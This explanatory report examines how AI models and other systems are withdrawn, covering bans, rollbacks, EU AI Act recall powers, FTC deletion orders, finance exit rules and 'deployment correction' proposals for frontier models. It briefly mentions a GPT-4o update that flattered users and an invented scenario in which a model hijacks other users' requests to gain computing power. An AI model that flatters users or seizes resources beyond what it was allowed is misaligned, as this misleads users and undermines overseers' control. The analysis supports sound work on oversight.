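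The quick recovery may have happened because people went back to working without ChatGPT or because they found a way around the block. Use of tools for evading internet restrictions rose in Italy after the ban, so evasion probably explains at least some of the recovery.

The earlier figure of one half applies to only two days, and later estimates were smaller or mixed. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which followed a larger group of GitHub users than the 2023 study, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. These studies used different samples and measures, so the safest conclusion is that the ban briefly disrupted some people's work.

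*Beyond Code* also explains why such studies may underestimate the effect on people who lost access. If a quarter of Italian developers evaded the ban and lost nothing, the average fall of 8.7% would come entirely from the other three-quarters, whose output must have fallen by 8.7 / 0.75, or 11.6%. Including developers who had never used ChatGPT would also make the average fall smaller.

The regulator could get ChatGPT switched off quickly because a single company controlled the service. It had no equivalent power over individuals who reached ChatGPT through a server in another country. The ban may still have achieved its main purpose, because the regulator wanted OpenAI to change its practices, and the company made changes to regain its Italian users.

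### Copies that nobody can recall

Discussing the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that "if this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back". He is right that the developer can't. If OpenAI had published the April update's weights, it could have posted a corrected version and asked people to switch, but each user would have had to replace their own copy. Some would never have heard about the problem, and others might have preferred the more flattering version.

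People who hold a copy of a model gain the control over its withdrawal that the developer loses. They can keep using an old version, or return to it later, for as long as they have hardware to run it on. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, its admirers could have kept it without OpenAI's permission, and a company in Patel's position could have ignored the retirement date.

Many American companies now use open-weight models from China because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. The chairs want to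 bar the models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

Their estimate that replacement would take years is a forecast, and it supports a policy they favour. The Pentagon's experience makes it plausible for the whole economy. It took the Pentagon seven months to replace one supplier's model, even with a chain of command, a list of contracts and a presidential order. Thousands of private companies have no common list of where they use Chinese models. Some may have bought software without knowing that it contains one, because a supplier can retrain an open-weight model and sell it under another name. A search for the original name would miss such software, as a search for "PredPol" could.

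A single company could often stop using a model much faster, especially if it uses the model for one task and has tested a replacement. A ban could also reduce use without eliminating every copy, because most businesses would obey it to keep their customers and contracts, and a file that nobody runs does little harm. But a deadline will not remove the copies that matter most, which belong to people who intend to ignore the ban.

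### How the AI cases compare with older systems

| System | Who ended its use | Time from decision or announcement to switch-off | What people used next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Developer | About a day | The previous version |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2026 | Developer | 15 days | Newer OpenAI models |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Regulator | About a day | Copilot, or ChatGPT through a workaround |
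| Claude at civilian agencies, 2026 | US president | Between hours and about a week | Other models, or none |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | US president and defence secretary | About seven months | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Phoenix payroll, Canada | Government | Over eight years so far | Dayforce, once it is ready |

The removal of Claude comes close to a natural experiment, because agencies received the same order about the same supplier on the same day. Some finished within hours, while the Pentagon needed until October. An administrator could block Claude where staff used it as a separate tool, but where it was part of other systems, the Pentagon had to replace it in each one with approved substitutes during a war. Johnson and colleagues had found the same difference between stand-alone chatbots and algorithms embedded in a bureaucracy.

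Even the slowest of these AI withdrawals was quick compared with Phoenix. One reason is that several companies sell models that do roughly the same things and take instructions in ordinary language, so a user can try the same request on another model in minutes. A payroll system, by contrast, has to reproduce every collective agreement exactly before anyone can rely on it. Replacing a model would take longer if an organisation had retrained it on its own data or connected it to many other programs, because the organisation would have to repeat that work and test the results.

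This supply of substitutes depends on a small number of companies, as it does for Swedish health records. The Pentagon replaced one leading American developer with three others, which protects it if one of them withdraws, raises its prices or falls behind, but protects it less against a fault they share. For example, any developer that trains its models on users' approval could end up with models that flatter, so a customer who left one developer because of flattery might find it at the next.

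None of the organisations in these cases planned to do the work without AI afterwards. OpenAI moved its users to other models, and the Pentagon would consider exceptions to its deadline where it had no workable alternative. By contrast, United's baggage handlers and Västra Götaland's doctors went back to older methods that still existed. Intelligence analysts can still read reports themselves, if they have kept the skill, but they could not read enough to assess a thousand targets a day. Without any model, the military would have had to hire many more analysts or assess fewer targets.

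## Which rules and contracts make a later exit possible?

The Pentagon relied on a single AI model for its classified work, so it had to arrange replacements after the president had ordered it to stop using the model. European Union law requires banks to do much of this work in advance. They must have an exit plan whenever they depend on an outside technology supplier for an important function. Some AI rules now move toward similar requirements, but the broadest do not apply yet.

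| Rule | Whom it binds | In force in December 2026? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: correct, disable, withdraw or recall a high-risk system | Suppliers | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act: suspend use of a risky system | Organisations using high-risk AI | No, same dates | None |
| EU AI Act: restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Developers | Yes, since August 2026 | Information requests and a public warning |
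| US guidance: stop high-impact AI that lacks safeguards | Federal agencies | Yes, deadline April 2026 | A few systems stopped |
| Model-deletion orders | Companies that settle with the Federal Trade Commission | Case by case | Since 2019, now less favoured |
| Exit plans for technology suppliers | EU financial firms | Yes, since January 2025 | Firms rarely publicise exits |
| Stop function for trading algorithms | EU trading firms | Yes, since January 2018 | Firms rarely publicise its use |

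### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, education, credit and policing. Under Article 20, a supplier with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawing a system means no longer supplying it, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have, so a supplier could withdraw a hiring tool while every existing customer kept using it.

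Article 26 covers the organisations that use these systems. They must suspend use, and tell the supplier and the authorities, if they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. They must also give the people overseeing the system enough training and authority, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short compared with the time errors have taken to be discovered. Australia began refunding Robodebt's false debts five years after the scheme started, and by then an agency with only six months of logs would have had little to recalculate from.

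Neither duty applies yet. Cooley, a law firm, explains that an amending law of July 2026 postponed them because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. A system on the market before its deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption may discourage suppliers from repairing flawed systems, because a significant redesign would subject them to the new duties.

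National authorities gained their own powers in August 2026. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a dangerous system in breach of the Act can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or recall the system. But until the high-risk rules apply, authorities can use this power mainly against prohibited practices and missing labels on AI content. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

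The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are further along. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but it prefers to start with informal talks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If a developer offers during such talks to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

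Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A month later, Euronews described the incidents as the Act's first enforcement test in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). None of these steps took a model off the market.

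A recall would work best on a hosted model, since nobody can retrieve the copies of an open-weight one.

### What US agencies did at the deadline

A 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires American federal agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI if they can't reduce its risks properly. They must also have a plan for discontinuing any such system that performs badly. They had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards, including testing before deployment, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal.

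FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet a federal deadline for AI risk management, and some did not reply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others, about 4% of the total, back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, but its own inventory listed a retired pilot. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an update.

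Other agencies decided that their systems were not high-impact after all. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools this way, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. These decisions may have been right, since a tool that helps to draft documents is rarely used to make decisions about a person. But each agency judges its own systems, and it can waive a safeguard that would obstruct critical work. The small number of withdrawals could mean that most systems were sound, or that agencies had learned to meet the requirements on paper. The inventories don't contain enough detail to show which.

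### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has sometimes made companies delete algorithms along with the data used to develop them. Otherwise a company could delete improperly obtained data and still benefit from it by keeping the model. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 action against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. In January 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, a photo-storage company, 90 days to delete any models it had developed with improperly obtained user data. Everalbum also had to file a compliance report, which the FTC promised to publish, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

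The 2023 settlement with Rite Aid went further. According to the FTC, the pharmacy chain had to delete customers' images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies to do the same. If it later used a similar system, it would have to stop whenever it could not control the risks, and its chief executive would have to certify compliance every year. The settlement also banned facial recognition for five years, but Rite Aid had stopped using it in 2020, so the ban only kept the chain from starting again. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, before anyone could see whether the other requirements worked.

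A company may also delete a model without being ordered to. In April 2026 the AI company Clarifai said it had deleted 3 million photos from the dating site OkCupid and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had settled with OkCupid and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai had obtained the photos in 2014 and did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use, so the deletion may have been only a small loss to the company.

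The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletion. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people saw it as one of "the more extreme measures", Law360 reported. The agency has also set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because the order burdened innovation, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*.

### Exit plans and stop functions in finance

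The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm must have a documented exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must cover the supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract. It must identify an alternative and explain how the firm would move its data there, or take the work back in-house, without disrupting its business or harming its customers. The contract must oblige the supplier to return data in an accessible format and to keep providing the service during a transition period.

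These requirements cover AI that a bank buys for an important function. They would have suited the Pentagon, which needed both an alternative and a transition period.

EU rules that took effect in January 2018 also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". They must be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange they use, and to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order. Knight Capital's staff could not identify the source of its orders or cancel them in time.

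Cancelling orders does not reverse trades that have already gone through. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, and its algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. British regulators, who had kept similar rules after the UK left the EU, fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024 for weak controls. The cancellation depended on the trader noticing the mistake, and an automatic limit on order size would have acted sooner.

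### What the rules make organisations test

Trading firms face the most specific tests. Every year they must validate their systems, run them at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months, and test their business continuity arrangements. They must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

The rule on exit plans is looser. Firms must test the plans "sufficiently" and review them periodically, but they don't have to leave a supplier or operate for a day without one. A firm might satisfy the rule by having managers talk through the steps in a meeting. They could discover that nobody knows where the data is, but the meeting wouldn't reveal that staff have forgotten how to do the work.

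From December 2027, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar way to bring them to a safe halt. An engineer can test the button in minutes, but finding out whether a benefits office could process the next day's claims without the software takes a longer trial, which the Act doesn't require. The safeguards in the OMB memorandum also focus on the AI itself. An organisation could therefore comply with either set of rules and still depend on its system as much as Canada depends on Phoenix.

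### What owners can arrange themselves

Organisations can prepare for an exit without waiting for a law. The evidence for the usual measures comes mostly from individual cases, since nobody seems to have compared similar organisations that did and did not use them.

A fallback requires yearly spending on equipment and on staff who practise the other way of working, and the organisation may never need it. Denver's experience supports paying for it early. If the original $5 million estimate for tugs and carts covered the same work as the eventual $63 million, buying the fallback in advance would have been worthwhile if the chance of failure was above about 8% (5/63), even ignoring the cost of the delay.

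Parallel running means operating the old and new systems together and comparing their results. It can nearly double the work while it lasts, which is partly why Canada shortened its planned move from Phoenix to Dayforce. It suits payroll, where both systems should produce the same amount for each employee. It is less informative for a language model, since two different answers can both be acceptable. The main evidence for parallel running is indirect and comes from organisations, such as the Canadian government, that had no working old system to return to.

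A staged rollout limits how many people a fault affects. Västra Götaland's small launch is the best example, because the region had only three days of records to reconcile. The drawback is having to support two systems, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs has now done for six years. Each stage also needs a check, since Knight installed its new code in stages and still missed a server.

Termination clauses set the cost of leaving in advance. England's health department lost bargaining power because it made a contractual promise it could not keep. One-year terms gave the American veterans' department some bargaining power, but a supplier that might lose the work every year will probably want a higher price or a termination fee. Customers can negotiate data-return clauses more cheaply before signing, while the supplier still has competitors. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has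 given customers of cloud services the right to switch providers and take their data with them.

An expiry date means someone has to decide whether to continue, which requires regular reviews. Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law, which set expiry dates for government agencies, in 1976. Most other American states followed, but several later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few agencies being closed. An expiry date also does little when nothing can replace the system.

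Naming a person with authority to stop a system has almost no drawbacks until that person raises a false alarm. Västra Götaland's regional director halted a dangerous launch within days, whereas Knight's technicians had no guidance on when to disconnect. Frimpong's AI debris checklist includes a named officer for the risks that remain after a system is withdrawn. An organisation also needs somebody who can stop the system before then, including at night and during holidays, and who will not lose their job over a reasonable mistake.

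### Correcting a frontier model after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) applied similar ideas to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. O'Brien and his colleagues argued that testing before release will miss some dangers, partly because users later find new ways to extend what a model can do, so developers should be ready to restrict a model already in use.

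A developer can correct a deployed model by blocking certain users, limiting how often people use it, removing some of its abilities, forbidding certain uses or shutting it down. The milder measures matter because a developer that can only shut a model down may hesitate until the harm is severe. OpenAI used a milder measure in April 2025, when it changed GPT-4o's instructions while preparing a full rollback.

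The four stages of their process are preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. During preparation, the developer decides what evidence will trigger a response. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, for example, staff would hold an emergency meeting. They could then limit the model to approved customers whose work is critical to safety, and move everyone else to an older model until they had fixed the problem.

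O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to permit these corrections and to require customers to have a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators, where an interruption could hurt people. Guarantees of availability should have exceptions for emergencies, so that a developer does not feel pressure to restore a dangerous model. The developer should also decide in advance what refunds it will owe.

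One of the paper's invented scenarios shows why staff need the authority to shut down a model themselves. At one in the morning, a model starts hijacking other users' requests to obtain more computing power. Too many bad answers trigger an automatic pause for most customers. By five, the security team has found evidence of a hack, but the chief executive is asleep. The team's leader follows a written plan and shuts the model down without waiting for permission. The paper compares such arrangements to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

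The 2023 paper's proposal excludes open-weight models because it depends on the developer controlling access, and a thief with a stolen copy could also ignore a shutdown. The paper predicts that developers will become less willing to act as customers grow more dependent. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. A developer that shuts down a popular model may also lose customers to a less careful rival. For some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, the paper suggests that limiting the use of AI may be safer than relying on a fallback. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes deployment corrections among several layers of defence, but it calls the 2023 paper "our report", so it is not an independent endorsement.

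Some AI developers have published policies on when they would withhold or withdraw a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking. It also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to take down any model it could not adequately protect and replace it with a less capable one. The company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, so the earlier policy is no longer a reliable guide to what it would do.

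Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, developers should restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks have become unacceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission takes the code into account when it judges whether a developer complies with the AI Act. Apart from Anthropic's substitute model, these promises include little about how customers would keep working after a shutdown.

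### The price of keeping a way out

All this preparation costs money, even if the system works and the organisation never needs to exit. Critics can reasonably object that preparing for an exit will discourage useful automation. A hospital that keeps paper forms ready for every task loses some of the time that new software was supposed to save. A supplier may also invest less in adapting a product for a customer who could leave next year.

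An invented example shows when the objection holds. Suppose an organisation pays 100 for a system and learns a year later whether it works. A good system is then worth 300. A bad one would lose 20 a year indefinitely, equivalent to a loss of 200 at a discount rate of 10%, and leaving it would also cost 200. The organisation could cut the exit cost to 50 by spending another 30 at the start on a fallback and better contract terms.

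| Chance that the system works | Expected value without preparation | Expected value with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −9 | 15 |
| 90% | 127 | 111 |

In the first row, the value with preparation is (0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 50) / 1.1 − 130, or about 15. Without preparation, the organisation would expect a loss and should not buy the system, so a cheap exit makes adoption more attractive. Similarly, in Dixit's model, a firm that can close cheaply is more willing to open. In the second row, preparation wastes 16, so a rule requiring the same precautions for every system would burden reliable ones needlessly. But the example counts only the owner's money. If a bad system also harmed outsiders, preparation would be worth more in both rows.

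David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the classic argument for reversibility in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve this dilemma. He argued that decision makers should expect to be wrong and favour choices whose errors show up quickly and cost little to correct.

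Not every system needs to be easy to leave, since a flexible option may cost too much or work too poorly to be worth having. An easy exit matters most when a system's results are uncertain and it is likely to become entrenched, as with software that decides benefits. Exit also becomes harder as staff leave and files change, even if the contract stays the same. Managers therefore have to keep funding the fallback through the years when the new system seems to be working and that money would be easiest to cut.
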